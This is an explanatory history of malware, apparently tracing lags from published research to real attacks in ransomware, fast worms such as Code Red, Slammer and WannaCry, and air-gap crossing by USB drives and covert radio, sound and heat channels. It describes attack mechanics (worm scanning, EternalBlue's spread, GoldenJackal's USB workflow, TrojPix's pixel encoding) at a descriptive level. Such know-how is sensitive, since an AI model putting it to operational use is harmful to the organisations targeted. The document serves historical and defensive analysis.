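CryptoLocker combined the blockers' method of payment with encryption that worked. SecureWorks' *CryptoLocker Ransomware*, an analysis from December 2013, dates the earliest samples to 5 September that year. The gang first emailed business people fake consumer complaints with the program attached. From 7 October it also spread the program through Gameover Zeus, a *botnet* (a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely). Gameover Zeus was built to steal bank passwords but could also install other programs on computers it had infected. In June 2014, the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* announced the seizure of CryptoLocker's servers. It cited estimates that the botnet had 500,000 to a million computers, and alleged that one man, Evgeniy Bogachev, was an administrator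 of both operations.

Once installed, CryptoLocker contacted one of the gang's servers and received a public key. It then encrypted each file with a separate AES key and encrypted those keys with the public key, again using functions built into Windows. The matching private key stayed on the server. Victims saw nothing until the program finished and displayed a countdown with a demand for $300 or two bitcoins. Those who paid generally got their files back, though it could take weeks. In November the gang opened a website for people who had missed the deadline and charged them ten bitcoins, which it soon reduced to two.

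SecureWorks estimated that CryptoLocker infected 200,000 to 250,000 computers in its first hundred days. How much money it made is much less certain. Payments traced through Bitcoin's public ledger came to 1,216 bitcoins, worth about $380,000 on the days the gang received them. That is a minimum, because most of the American victims who paid used MoneyPak instead. The U.S. Department of Justice quoted "one estimate" of more than $27 million in the first two months. To reach that total at $300 each, 90,000 victims would have had to pay, more than a third of the 234,000 computers infected by April 2014. Even at $700 each, about one in six would have had to pay. The true figure for those two months was probably a few million dollars.

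### Ten years or seventeen

Young and Yung presented their paper in May 1996, and the intervals run from there.

| Event | Date | Time after the paper |
|---|---|---|
| AIDS Trojan | December 1989 | minus 6 years 5 months |
| First Gpcode with a public key | January 2006 | 9 years 8 months |
| First Gpcode that analysts couldn't undo | November 2010 | 14 years 6 months |
| CryptoLocker | September 2013 | 17 years 4 months |

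The lag is just under ten years if the technique is cryptoviral extortion, but negative if it is simply holding files to ransom, because Popp's disks came before the demonstration. Seventeen years is the time to mass harm. A stricter definition of mass harm would make it longer, because WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread ransom demands around the world by themselves, date from 2017.

The ten-year figure ends with the Gpcode of January 2006, the first malicious use of the technique. But its 56-bit key gave the attacker almost no advantage over a competent analyst, so the attacker used the technique without getting its benefit. A forecast of when victims would no longer be able to recover their files without paying should have given 2010 as the date.

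### Did criminals read the paper?

Gpcode's slow progress suggests that its author didn't know of Young and Yung's design. They used a 512-bit key in 1995, and someone following their design would probably not have started with a home-made cipher and then moved to a 56-bit key ten years after their work. Gpcode's author did know of PGP, a popular program for encrypting email, and put PGP's name in the headers of encrypted files to mislead analysts. PGP also encrypts a random key with a public key, so the author could have got the idea from there.

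CryptoLocker's handling of keys also suggests that it was invented independently of the 1996 protocol. Young and Yung's protocol used one public key for all victims, and the attacker never released the matching private key. CryptoLocker's servers appear to have kept a different pair of keys for each victim, since the late-payment website searched a database for the private key that matched the victim's files. Young and Yung had considered using several public keys but thought carrying them in a virus would take a lot of resources. By 2013 a program could download a key over the internet.

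CryptoDefense, an imitation of CryptoLocker that appeared in February 2014, repeated the mistake of 1989. It left the decryption key on the victim's computer, according to the IACP Cyber Center. Its makers took about three months to fix the mistake.

It seems more likely that the criminals worked out the scheme from ordinary cryptography, though academic papers on it may have had some influence. Young published a paper in 2005 on building such a virus with Microsoft's encryption functions, which both Gpcode and CryptoLocker later used, but those functions were available to any Windows programmer. If the criminals did work out the scheme themselves, keeping the 1996 paper secret would have delayed them little and given defenders less warning.

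### Was payment the bottleneck?

The usual explanation for the long delay, that ransomware needed Bitcoin, is partly right because payment was a serious obstacle in 1989. A banker's draft took days to arrive, named the company it was payable to, and had to be posted to an address the police could watch. Few victims would send one to Panama in the hope of receiving a disk in return.

By 2004, Gpcode's author could collect small sums through Yandex from people in the same country. The police were little threat, because Russian law required an official complaint from a victim before they could open a case, and most victims didn't make one. Vouchers then made it practical to collect from strangers abroad. The March 2011 version of Gpcode combined strong encryption with a $125 ransom that victims could conveniently pay in Ukash vouchers, two and a half years before CryptoLocker. Bitcoin can't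 be what made the difference in 2013, because it had been available since 2009 and most of CryptoLocker's American victims ignored the Bitcoin option, as bitcoins were hard to buy.

Delivery is a more plausible explanation for the delay. The Gpcode of 2010 and 2011 infected people who happened to visit a compromised website, while CryptoLocker's gang could install its program on computers that a large botnet already controlled. Krebs on Security (2013) reported that many of the CryptoLocker attacks began on machines infected with Zeus. The blockers' profits may also have delayed the move to encryption. A gang that could make $54,000 in a day with a fake police notice had little reason to learn cryptography until victims began to recognize the notices as fake. Some blocker gangs seem to have switched to encryption later. Sophos' *CryptoWall Ransomware* found similarities between CryptoWall,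 a successor to CryptoLocker, and an older family of blockers called Tobfy.

Bitcoin mattered more for later ransomware. It worked in countries where shops didn't sell MoneyPak, and it had no issuing company that could refuse a payment. It also suited much larger ransoms. Hollywood Presbyterian, a Los Angeles hospital, paid $17,000 in bitcoin to get its data back, a sum that would have been awkward to pay with supermarket vouchers. In 2017, Young and Yung cited an estimate that ransomware was bringing in $1 billion a year.

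## Fast worms from prediction to outbreak, 1994 to 2017

Macro viruses took about eight months to get from demonstration to real attacks, compared with the seventeen years ransomware took to get from a conference paper to an epidemic. A macro is a small program, stored in a document, that a word processor can run to automate repetitive work. In December 1994 Joel McNamara wrote a macro virus for Microsoft Word, called DMV, to show that opening a document could infect a computer. It displayed messages describing what it was doing. By the summer of 1995 Concept, a macro virus written by someone else, was spreading in offices.

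McNamara appears not to have released DMV until Concept was already spreading. If so, Concept's author had no public demonstration to copy, and the lag between demonstration and attack is zero or negative. The eight months would then be only the time between two people having the same idea.

Concept was very easy to copy. Word stored macros as readable text in a simple programming language, so anyone who received an infected document could see how the virus worked and save an altered version. Most earlier PC viruses were in machine code, which takes skill to read and more to change. Macro viruses could also spread more easily because people exchanged documents much more often than programs. Melissa, a macro virus of 1999, mailed itself to people in the victim's address book. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that Melissa reached about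 100,000 computers and that ILOVEYOU, an email worm of 2000, reached about 50 million.

Both needed people to open an attachment. Code Red, the following year, did not.

### Code Red and the fifteen-minute worm

On 18 June 2001 the security company eEye published a flaw in Microsoft's web-server software. Code Red, a worm that exploited the flaw, appeared 25 days later, on 13 July. Each infected server ran 99 searches at once, trying random internet addresses and attacking any vulnerable server it found. The first version hardly spread because a programming mistake made every copy try the same addresses. A corrected version began to spread on 19 July. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, put that day's infections at more than 359,000. The worm was supposed to use the infected servers to overwhelm the White House website with traffic, but Science News reported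 at the time that this attack failed.

Nicholas Weaver, a graduate student at Berkeley, thought that a better-designed worm could infect every vulnerable machine in fifteen minutes. He called it a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's remark about everyone being famous for fifteen minutes. UMBC AgentWeb's *Viruses and worms* (2005) dates his analysis to 11 August 2001. Boing Boing's *The Warhol Worm* (2001) reprinted a passage in which Weaver assumed a million vulnerable machines, so that one random probe in 4,000 would find one. The first copies of the worm would send 1.2 million probes a second, enough to find 300 victims. It would have 30,000 machines by the second minute and more than 70,000 after the third.

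Five days later, *Flash Worms* (Staniford, 2001) cut the predicted time to thirty seconds. Stuart Staniford, who ran the security company Silicon Defense, described a "flash worm" that would carry a list of vulnerable servers prepared in advance, so it would hardly need to search.

Dyson disputed this in *What, Me Worry About Warhol Worms?* (2001), arguing that a worm would lose time waiting for replies because many internet addresses have no machine behind them and some machines don't answer. Others debated whether the worm's own traffic would clog the network first. Robert Graham, in a comment that appears in Staniford's *Flash Worms and congestion* (2001), thought the debate showed why people write worms. Experts believe only experiments, he argued, so a person who wanted to prove that a worm could take down the internet in thirty seconds would have to release one.

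### The growth model

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, turned the argument into a model that they could check against Code Red. It uses four quantities:

- N is the number of vulnerable machines, which the model treats as fixed.
- a is the proportion of those machines that the worm has infected, from 0 to 1.
- t is the time in hours.
- K is the number of machines that one infected machine finds and infects per hour at the start, when nearly all the others are still clean.

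At any moment there are Na infected machines. Each would infect K more per hour, except that a proportion a of the machines it finds already have the worm, which leaves K(1 − a). The number of new infections in a short time dt is therefore N da = Na × K(1 − a) dt, or, after dividing both sides by N dt:

da/dt = K a (1 − a)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes epidemics in which everyone is equally likely to infect everyone else. Its solution is a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T))), where T is when the worm has infected half the machines. At first a is tiny and 1 − a is almost 1, so the number of infections doubles every (ln 2)/K hours. Growth slows later because the copies increasingly find machines that are already infected.

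The Chemical Abstracts Service logged Code Red's probes hour by hour on 19 July. Staniford and colleagues got a reasonable fit to its data with K = 1.8 and T = 11.9, which puts the worm at half of its eventual victims just before noon, US Central time. A K of 1.8 means a doubling time of 23 minutes, though Moore and colleagues give 37 minutes for the same worm. Spreading from one machine to half of 359,000 would take about seven hours at the faster rate and eleven at the slower, so an alert administrator had some time to react in either case.

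Code Red stopped spreading at midnight, as its author had programmed it to, and when it started again on 1 August, K was only about 0.7. The program had not changed, so there must have been fewer machines left for it to infect. Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable machines in eleven days.

K depends on how fast each infected machine sends probes and how likely each probe is to find a victim. The internet has about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so with 359,000 vulnerable machines, one random probe in 12,000 would succeed. A K of 1.8 then means that each infected machine sent only six probes per second. Code Red was slow because it had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer. Dyson had said this would hold back a Warhol worm.

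Staniford and colleagues pointed out that a worm could probe much faster, up to the limit of its internet connection. They also noted that most of the time a worm needs to spread goes into infecting the first 10,000 or so machines. A worm that started with a list of likely victims could infect that many in seconds, and its copies could then divide up the remaining addresses to avoid searching the same ones twice.

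### Slammer

Shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer, or Sapphire, began infecting computers that ran Microsoft's database software. The worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet, about a tenth the size of Code Red. It used a type of message that needs no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. Moore and colleagues estimated that the average machine sent about 4,000 copies a second early on, and the highest rate they observed directly was 26,000 a second.

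In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. They counted about 75,000 victims, which is a minimum because their monitors could not detect them all.

Doubling every 8.5 seconds, the worm would spread from one machine to half of the 75,000 machines in 15.2 doublings, or 129 seconds. The logistic model gives a slightly longer time, 138 seconds, because growth is already slowing by the halfway point. In that model, the growth rate K is (ln 2)/8.5, or 0.0815 per second, and the time from one machine to half is ln(74,999)/K. The worm would reach 90 per cent 27 seconds later, after a total of two minutes and 45 seconds.

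(A K of 0.0815 per second is 4.9 new infections per machine per minute. Moore and colleagues give seven, but that seems to be the number of times the infected population doubled in a minute.)

In reality, Slammer took up to ten minutes to infect 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines, because it ran out of network bandwidth. If all 75,000 machines had kept up the early average, they would have sent 300 million probes a second in total, but the rate levelled off at about 55 million after three minutes. Machines that shared a connection competed for its bandwidth, and some networks failed completely under the load. The people who raised congestion as an objection in 2001 were therefore partly right, but it slowed Slammer only after the worm had spread around the world.

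Slammer had no destructive payload, but its traffic disabled cash machines, led to cancelled flights and knocked out data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Many sites began blocking the packets within an hour, which eased the congestion, but by then the worm had infected nearly every vulnerable machine.

Nobody knows whether Slammer's author had read the 2002 paper. Moore and colleagues found no clue to the author's identity, location or motive. The code shows little sign of the paper's influence. Slammer had no list of victims and no way to divide up the addresses, and it picked targets with a random-number generator that the author had programmed incorrectly. It did clearly draw on other research, since much of its code came from a published exploit for the database flaw. The flaw and Microsoft's patch for it had both been public since July 2002.

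Weaver correctly predicted the speed 17 months in advance. He had published a calculation, and the later paper added simulations, but the attack itself was the first working demonstration of a worm this fast, so this case doesn't give a lag from demonstration to attack.

Flash worms, by contrast, have not gone from prediction to outbreak. In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, Staniford, Moore and colleagues simulated a version of Slammer that carried a list of targets prepared in advance, and found that it could reach 95 per cent of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. They admitted that their earlier figure of thirty seconds had been a gross overestimate. Ordinary random searching was already too fast for any human response, so an attacker had little to gain from preparing a list.

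### Why the hobbyists stopped

Slammer came near the end of a period in which one person could disrupt a large part of the internet. Halstead and Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, tried to establish who had launched each of 17 major worms from a list compiled by Tom Johansmeyer.

| Worms that appeared in | Lone hackers | Probably lone hackers | Unknown | Organized groups | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
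| 1999–2004 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2007–2008 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2017 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The list includes only worms that someone has publicly claimed caused more than $800 million in damage, and many of those claims are unreliable. At a single congressional hearing in 2003, estimates of the damage from the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. But Halstead and Righetti found no reason to think that the claims had become more or less exaggerated over time, and the decline is too steep for exaggeration to explain.

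The hobbyists often had little to gain. Those who wrote Sasser and ILOVEYOU seem to have wanted to prove their skill, much as Graham had suggested. Proving it then became harder. Most of the early worms travelled by email, and a filter that Microsoft introduced in 2003 was catching more than 90 per cent of unwanted mail by the next year. Microsoft also began to release patches on a regular schedule, and gave the worms as the reason. In 2004 it changed the default update settings in Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date machines rose from 5 to 90 per cent.

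The effort needed to write a worm also grew. Calleja and colleagues (2018), cited by Halstead and Righetti, estimate that ILOVEYOU took about two person-weeks, Sasser two person-months and MyDoom eight person-months.

Organized criminals could still release a fast worm, but they had reasons not to. In 2008 a Ukrainian group released Conficker, which infected about ten million computers. The worm attracted so much attention from security experts and the police that the group never used those computers for a major attack. Ransomware gangs also have to negotiate with their victims, which is easier with a few rich companies than with a million people.

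### The leak of 2017

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a way past the improved defences. By 2012 at the latest its analysts had written EternalBlue, an exploit for an old file-sharing system that Windows still supported. It needed no password and no action by the user, and it gave the attacker complete control of the machine. The agency used it for spying for at least five years. Halstead and Righetti trace what happened after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it, along with other NSA tools:

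| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | Sandworm, a Russian state hacking group, starts work on NotPetya |
| 9 February 2017 | Researchers find an early WannaCry that cannot spread by itself |
| Early 2017 | The NSA warns Microsoft about the stolen exploits |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May 2017 | North Korea's WannaCry begins to spread |
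| 27 June 2017 | Russia's NotPetya begins to spread |

WannaCry was ransomware that spread as a worm. Each infected machine searched its local network and random internet addresses for others without the patch, broke in with EternalBlue and encrypted their files. It infected about 230,000 computers in about seven hours. The program tried to contact an unregistered web address and stopped encrypting if it got a response. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, registered the address and learned only afterwards that this had ended most of the damage. WannaCry failed as extortion. Its operators had no way to tell which victims had paid, and its Bitcoin addresses received only about $250,000.

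NotPetya looked like ransomware, but nobody could decrypt the files. Sandworm distributed it through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that 80 per cent of Ukrainian firms used. Inside a company's network it spread with EternalBlue and a second NSA exploit. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines, which let it into patched computers. Sandworm meant to hurt Ukraine, but NotPetya also spread to foreign companies whose networks were connected to their Ukrainian offices. It got into the shipping company Maersk through one computer running M.E.Doc.

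The best evidence on cost is for NotPetya. Crosignani and colleagues (2023) added up $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight large firms outside Ukraine and estimated that their customers lost another $7.3 billion in profits. Some of that money must have gone to competitors, which inflates the total, but the total also omits Ukrainian victims. Halstead and Righetti also tried scaling up a Ukrainian minister's estimate, which gave only $2.6 billion, and they settled on a range of $3 billion to $10 billion. For WannaCry they suggest $1 billion to $4 billion, with less confidence. The lower figure is based largely on English hospitals' losses, and the upper one assumes that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection.

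Halstead and Righetti think either worm could have done about $100 billion of damage with modest changes. One of their calculations assumes that WannaCry had no off switch, that no machine had the patch and that infections kept doubling every 1.2 hours. Ten more hours would then bring 78 million infections and $674 billion in damage. They consider this too high, because growth would slow and people would unplug their machines. The doubling time doesn't fit the start of the outbreak well either. A worm that began on one computer and doubled every 1.2 hours would take 21 hours to reach 230,000, but WannaCry took about seven, so it must have started on thousands of machines or spread much faster at first. The $100 billion figure has better support from scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's, which put the cost of a similar attack at $85 billion to $193 billion.

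### Was the exploit the hard part?

Halstead and Righetti argue that the lack of an *elite exploit* keeps most people from launching such a worm. They define this as an exploit that works without any action by the victim, lets the attacker run any code with at least an administrator's powers, and is effective against more than ten million machines. The other parts are much cheaper. A program to encrypt or wipe files sells for around $1,000, while brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, and Halstead and Righetti estimate that this work cost $182,000 to $910,000, depending on whether one person or five did it.

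The leak was close to an experiment on this question because it gave everyone the hardest part, elite exploits, on the same day. The list of major worms has no entries between Conficker in 2008 and the leak, then two in the eleven weeks after it. A third worm, EternalRocks, appeared about a month after the leak and used seven of the stolen tools. It did no deliberate damage, and its author withdrew it when the press noticed. This fits the idea that getting elite exploits had been the obstacle.

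But if getting an exploit had been the only obstacle, hobbyists should have returned to writing worms in 2017, when one was free. Halstead and Righetti estimate that there are about a million amateur hackers in the world, and think it almost certain that at least one would release a destructive worm if able to. Yet both destructive worms that year came from governments, and even North Korea's professionals made serious mistakes in theirs. Building the rest of the worm was evidently too difficult for most amateurs, at least in the few months before most machines had the patch.

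The leak also doesn't prove that the two governments lacked exploits of their own. Halstead and Righetti think Russia was probably able to develop them. They consider, without settling on it, the explanation that Russia used the leaked exploit because it was saving its own for espionage. An exploit loses most of its value once defenders have seen it, and the Shadow Brokers had already published EternalBlue, so Russia would have given up little by using it in a worm. On this explanation, the leak let Russia attack without sacrificing an exploit of its own, but didn't make it any more capable.

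The argument also applies only to well-defended machines. Of the 13 worms from 1999 to 2004, Halstead and Righetti count two that used an elite exploit, and ILOVEYOU, which didn't use one, reached far more computers than WannaCry. Elite exploits became the bottleneck after filters and automatic updates closed the easier routes. Even in 2017, some of the damage didn't depend on elite exploits, because NotPetya also got in through stolen passwords and a trusted accounting program.

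Despite those limits, the leak shows how short the wait can be once someone else has done the hardest part. WannaCry came 28 days after EternalBlue became public and NotPetya came 74 days after, though Sandworm may have had the stolen exploits since February. Code Red appeared 25 days after its flaw was published. Slammer took six months, even though there was a published exploit to borrow from. These intervals are for single flaws, and the technique of writing worms was decades old by 2017. They were also short because the attackers had prepared. North Korea already had working ransomware in February and needed only a way to spread it. In March 2017, a forecaster would have learned more by asking who had a nearly finished worm than by considering that the last big one was eight years earlier.

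The NSA was breaking into computers with EternalBlue at least five years before the public saw it, so the lag from public demonstration to real attacks is negative. The patch came out only after the agency learned that it had lost control of the exploit, a month before the Shadow Brokers released it and two months before WannaCry. The patch protected the machines it was installed on, but WannaCry infected 230,000 machines whose owners had not installed it.

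## Crossing air gaps: USB drives and covert channels, 1985 to 2026

Armies, power companies and stock exchanges keep their most sensitive computers off outside networks to avoid attacks like WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread over networks. Spies have often crossed these air gaps anyway, by infecting USB drives that people carry from one side to the other. Researchers have shown that malware can also send data out of an isolated computer without a drive, through the computer's radio leakage, noise, light or heat. Both methods are called "jumping the air gap", but attackers were using removable media before anyone demonstrated it, while the second method has no confirmed use 28 years after its first demonstration.

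### Carried in on a drive

Elk Cloner and Brain spread on floppy disks between computers that had no network connection, so people have been carrying malware across air gaps by hand since 1982. The best-known military case came in 2008, when the US Defense Department found a worm called agent.btz on its classified networks. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, later said it had arrived on a flash drive plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East.

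Agent.btz copied itself to any drive that someone connected to an infected computer, and added a small file called autorun.inf. Windows looked for that file on newly connected drives and could start the program listed in it. The worm could therefore reach a classified computer as soon as someone plugged in a drive that had been used on an infected one. The clean-up took about fourteen months.

Stuxnet, which antivirus analysts in Belarus found in 2010, had to reach isolated control systems at an Iranian enrichment plant. One version used an autorun file, which Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz reproduce in *Jumping the air gap*. The file added a second "Open" command to the USB drive's menu, and anyone who chose the wrong one ran Stuxnet. A later version exploited a zero-day in the way Windows displayed the icons of shortcut files, so the victim only had to open the drive's folder. Stuxnet's operators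 couldn't count on sending it orders inside the plant, so it carried everything it needed to find and sabotage the right equipment.

### Seventeen espionage tools

The security company ESET (2021) compared all the publicly known malware built to work across air gaps. It counted a program or set of programs only if it gave an isolated computer an offline way to communicate with the attacker, either in both directions or only outwards. This excluded worms that reached an isolated computer by accident and had no way to report back.

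ESET found 17 cases over about 15 years, four of which came to light in the first half of 2020. It had no malware samples for three of the 17, which appear only in the Vault 7 papers, leaked CIA documents that describe the tools as operating between 2013 and 2016.

All 17 attacked Windows and used USB drives to cross the gap. All were for spying, and at least one was also for sabotage. ESET attributed every one to an "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled and patient group that usually works for a government. More than three-quarters used autorun files or malicious shortcuts.

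The definition only partly explains this. It requires a channel back to the attacker, which ordinary criminals seldom need, so it favours malware used by spies. But it would also have covered malware that communicated by sound or radio, and ESET found none.

In most cases, the attackers never had to go near the target. They infected a computer with an internet connection, often by email, and waited for an employee to move a drive between that computer and the isolated one. In the rarer "offline" cases, an accomplice on site apparently prepared the drive and collected the data. About half of the tools could only bring data out, so the attackers could not send new instructions.

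### GoldenJackal and later cases

In 2024 ESET described two further toolsets, both from a spy group called GoldenJackal. The group used one against a South Asian embassy in Belarus from August 2019, and the other against a government organization in the European Union between May 2022 and March 2024. ESET reconstructed how the embassy attack worked:

1. Malware on a computer with internet access copies itself to a USB drive. It probably hides a folder there and takes on the folder's name and icon.
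2. Someone plugs the drive into an isolated computer and clicks on the false folder. This installs a program that ESET calls GoldenDealer, which writes a description of the computer to the drive.
3. When the drive returns to the first computer, GoldenDealer sends the description to the attackers, who reply with more programs.
4. On the drive's next visit to the isolated computer, GoldenDealer runs those programs without any further click.

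GoldenDealer also marks each drive to record which side of the gap it has visited, and uses only drives that have been on both sides. ESET never found the component that copied stolen files from the isolated computer to the drive, but it found the one that collected them on the other side.

North Korean spies were using much the same method in late 2025. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign in which one program hid the files on a USB drive and replaced them with shortcuts of the same names. When a victim tried to open one of these files on another computer, the shortcut infected that computer. A second program then used a hidden folder, disguised as the Windows recycle bin, to carry commands in one direction and stolen data in the other.

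One recent case may not involve a government. VPNCentral's *Advanced Crypto Mining Malware Targets Air-Gapped Systems* reports that the security company Trellix found a cryptocurrency miner spreading from pirated office software to isolated computers on external drives. But a miner earns nothing unless it can send its results over the internet, so these crossings were probably accidental. The miner would not meet ESET's definition if it had no way to communicate back across the gap.

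The lag for removable media is zero or negative. Elk Cloner spread on disks before anyone had publicly demonstrated a virus, and spies seem to have used drives to bring data back from air-gapped computers before anyone had demonstrated the technique.

### From eavesdropping to transmitting

In 1985, Wim van Eck, a Dutch computer researcher, published the first open paper on radio leakage from computers. Using about $15 worth of equipment, he reconstructed the picture on a monitor from tens of metres away. The attack needed no malware, but it could capture only what the monitor was displaying.

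In 1998 Markus Kuhn and Ross Anderson of Cambridge University showed that software could control the leakage. Their program displayed patterns that made the video equipment emit an AM radio signal, which malware could use to transmit any data it found on the computer. This was a *covert channel*, a way of sending data through something not built to carry it. In 2001 Erik Thiele released a program that used this principle to play *Für Elise* on a cheap radio in the same room.

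The US government had also considered this possibility. An NSA document, partly declassified in 1999, distinguishes between TEMPEST, the accidental leakage that van Eck exploited, and TEAPOT, the study of leakage that an enemy deliberately provokes. Some agency may therefore have used the technique before 1998, but the document contains no evidence that any did.

Researchers later found many other channels. In 2013 Michael Hanspach and Michael Goetz in Germany used ordinary speakers and microphones to pass data between laptops as sound at the upper limit of human hearing. Each laptop relayed the data to the next until it reached one with an internet connection. In 2014 Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel presented AirHopper, which made a screen cable send FM radio signals to a nearby mobile phone.

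AirHopper was the first in a long series. Guri's group went on to send data through heat passing between neighbouring computers, the noise of cooling fans and the flicker of a hard drive's light. *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) used sound from the pixels of a screen. Outside the group, Xiao, Feng and Han (2026), in *Turning GPU into an FM Radio*, used a graphics processor, and Ahmed (2026), in *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs*, reported a channel that works through USB power controls and changes in phone charging.

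### How a video cable becomes a radio

The fastest of these channels uses the same source as Kuhn and Anderson's. In *TrojPix*, a 2026 paper from Shandong University, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues turned a modern digital video cable into a transmitter without visibly changing the picture.

A computer sends a picture to its screen one pixel at a time, row by row. A common high-definition screen that refreshes 60 times a second receives 148.5 million pixels a second, including blank margins around the picture. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and the cable carries each value as a pattern of ten on-off signals. The rapid switching makes the cable emit weak radio waves, and their strength depends partly on the patterns. No one can see a blue value change by one step, but the change alters the pattern and therefore the radio signal.

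Malware on the computer can use this to send a file. It needs only an ordinary user's access rights. It turns the file's ones and zeros into small colour changes in successive blocks of pixels, which must be wide enough for the receiver to tell apart. In most of the tests, the receiver measured the signal 10 million times a second, or about once every 15 pixels. A known sequence at the start of each message marks where the receiver should begin, and extra bits let it correct errors.

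Zhang and colleagues tested 12 monitors and 15 cables. At 20 metres the receiver got about 1 per cent of the bits wrong, and error correction fixed them. At 120 metres it got about 9 per cent wrong. Thirty centimetres of concrete made little difference at 10 metres. None of 50 volunteers noticed any change to the picture. The malware could also display a black screen so that the monitor seemed to be off. In either mode it stopped transmitting when someone used the computer.

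The top speed, 8.1 million bits a second, was reached at 20 metres. The longest range, 208 metres, came from a separate outdoor test in which the receiver picked up one complete packet of data (The Hacker News, *New TrojPix Attack Leaks Data From Air-Gapped Systems via Video Cable Emissions*, 2026).

### Nine days for a megabyte

Most covert channels are far slower. At 10 bits a second, a megabyte (eight million bits) takes 800,000 seconds to send, or just over nine days. The table does the same calculation for five channels, using the speeds and ranges that Zhang and colleagues list. It includes *TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025), an earlier video-cable channel that visibly disturbed the screen.

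| Channel | Carrier | Longest range | Top speed, bits per second | Time for one megabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitWhisper, 2015 | Heat | 0.4 m | 0.002 | 127 years |
| Hanspach and Goetz, 2013 | Ultrasound | 19.7 m | 20 | 4.6 days |
| AirHopper, 2014 | Radio from a video cable | 7 m | 480 | 4.6 hours |
| *TEMPEST-LoRa*, 2025 | Radio from a video cable | 87.5 m | 21,600 | 6 minutes |
| TrojPix, 2026 | Radio from a video cable | 208 m | 8,100,000 | 1 second |

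Under more ordinary conditions, at 10 metres, TrojPix took about four seconds to send a megabyte.

A USB stick can copy a megabyte in a fraction of a second. If an employee carries a full 64-gigabyte stick out of the building once a day, the average speed is about 5.9 million bits a second, not far below TrojPix's record. Sending the same data at 10 bits a second would take about 1,600 years.

But a 256-bit encryption key takes only 26 seconds to send at 10 bits a second, and it may let the attacker decrypt a great deal of data already intercepted elsewhere. Even the slower channels could therefore be worth using against the right target.

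### Two possible exceptions

In 2013 the security researcher Dragos Ruiu said he had found malware that passed data between his isolated laptops by ultrasound. He called it badBIOS. Hanspach and Goetz showed the same year that such a channel could work, which made the claim more believable. But no independent analyst has confirmed that the malware existed, so badBIOS doesn't meet the WildList's standard of evidence.

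The second candidate is much better documented. A leaked NSA catalogue published in 2013 lists Cottonmouth, a USB plug with a hidden radio transmitter and receiver. It gave the agency a two-way link to malicious software on an isolated computer. Someone had to get the altered plug into the building, whereas the channels in the table use parts that the computer already has. *USBee* (Guri, Monitz and Elovici, 2016) later showed that software alone could make an unmodified USB device transmit 20 to 80 bytes a second.

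Whether Cottonmouth is an exception depends on how broadly one defines the technique. If any use of radio to get data across an air gap counts, the NSA had a product for it before most of the academic work, and the lag may well be negative. A narrower definition, making ordinary hardware transmit as Kuhn and Anderson demonstrated, excludes Cottonmouth. The narrower definition is better here because an implanted radio is essentially a bug, and spies had been planting those for decades. The catalogue also shows that the agency had the device, but not where it used it.

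On the narrower definition, ESET's finding from 2021 still appears to hold in December 2026. GoldenJackal and the North Korean group both used USB drives. In July, SC Media's *New TrojPix technique uses screen pixels to exfiltrate data from air-gapped computers* (2026) still contrasted TrojPix with real attacks, which "often use USB drives". The case is therefore censored, with a lag of at least 28 years. Counting every channel as a separate technique would produce many censored cases but greatly exaggerate the evidence, since the same few obstacles probably explain all of them.

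### Why the channels go unused

A covert channel only gets data out, so the attacker must first infect the air-gapped computer. If the malware arrived on a USB drive, another drive can usually carry the data out, and a radio channel would add work and risk without giving the attacker anything new. A radio channel would be more useful if the malware arrived some other way, for example on a computer infected before delivery.

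Another difficulty is that somebody has to put a receiving antenna within range of the building, or infect a phone that an employee carries close to the right computer. An operator near a military site can be arrested, while the people behind a typical USB attack can stay in another country and rely on an unsuspecting employee to carry the drive. The need for a nearby receiver seems a better explanation than slowness, since TrojPix has largely overcome slowness but still needs an antenna nearby.

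Attackers have also found new ways to use USB drives when defenders blocked the old ones. Microsoft patched more than ten critical flaws in shortcut files in the decade before ESET's study. GoldenJackal and the North Korean group didn't need such a flaw, because they tricked people into clicking on a fake folder or document. Criminals also still use the drives. Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* reported in November 2026 that a worm whose servers police had seized in 2019 was spreading again. Attackers generally prefer methods that take less effort and money, which probably also explains why some of the firmware and processor attacks have no recorded use.

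Spies may be using covert channels without anyone noticing. Security companies learn about much new malware from reports that their products send over the internet, and isolated computers send none. ESET notes that several of the 17 tools it studied operated for years before anyone exposed them. USB malware leaves traces on drives and on connected computers, where antivirus software can find them, but a radio channel might leave traces only on the isolated machine.

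Leaked documents provide a partial check because they don't depend on anyone detecting an attack. The three CIA tools in ESET's study all used USB drives, and the NSA's Cottonmouth used altered hardware. Neither leak is known to include a tool that makes unmodified hardware transmit. The sample is small and about ten years old, but it suggests that two of the best-equipped agencies relied on other methods. Widespread secret use of such tools therefore seems unlikely, though a few undiscovered cases would not be surprising.

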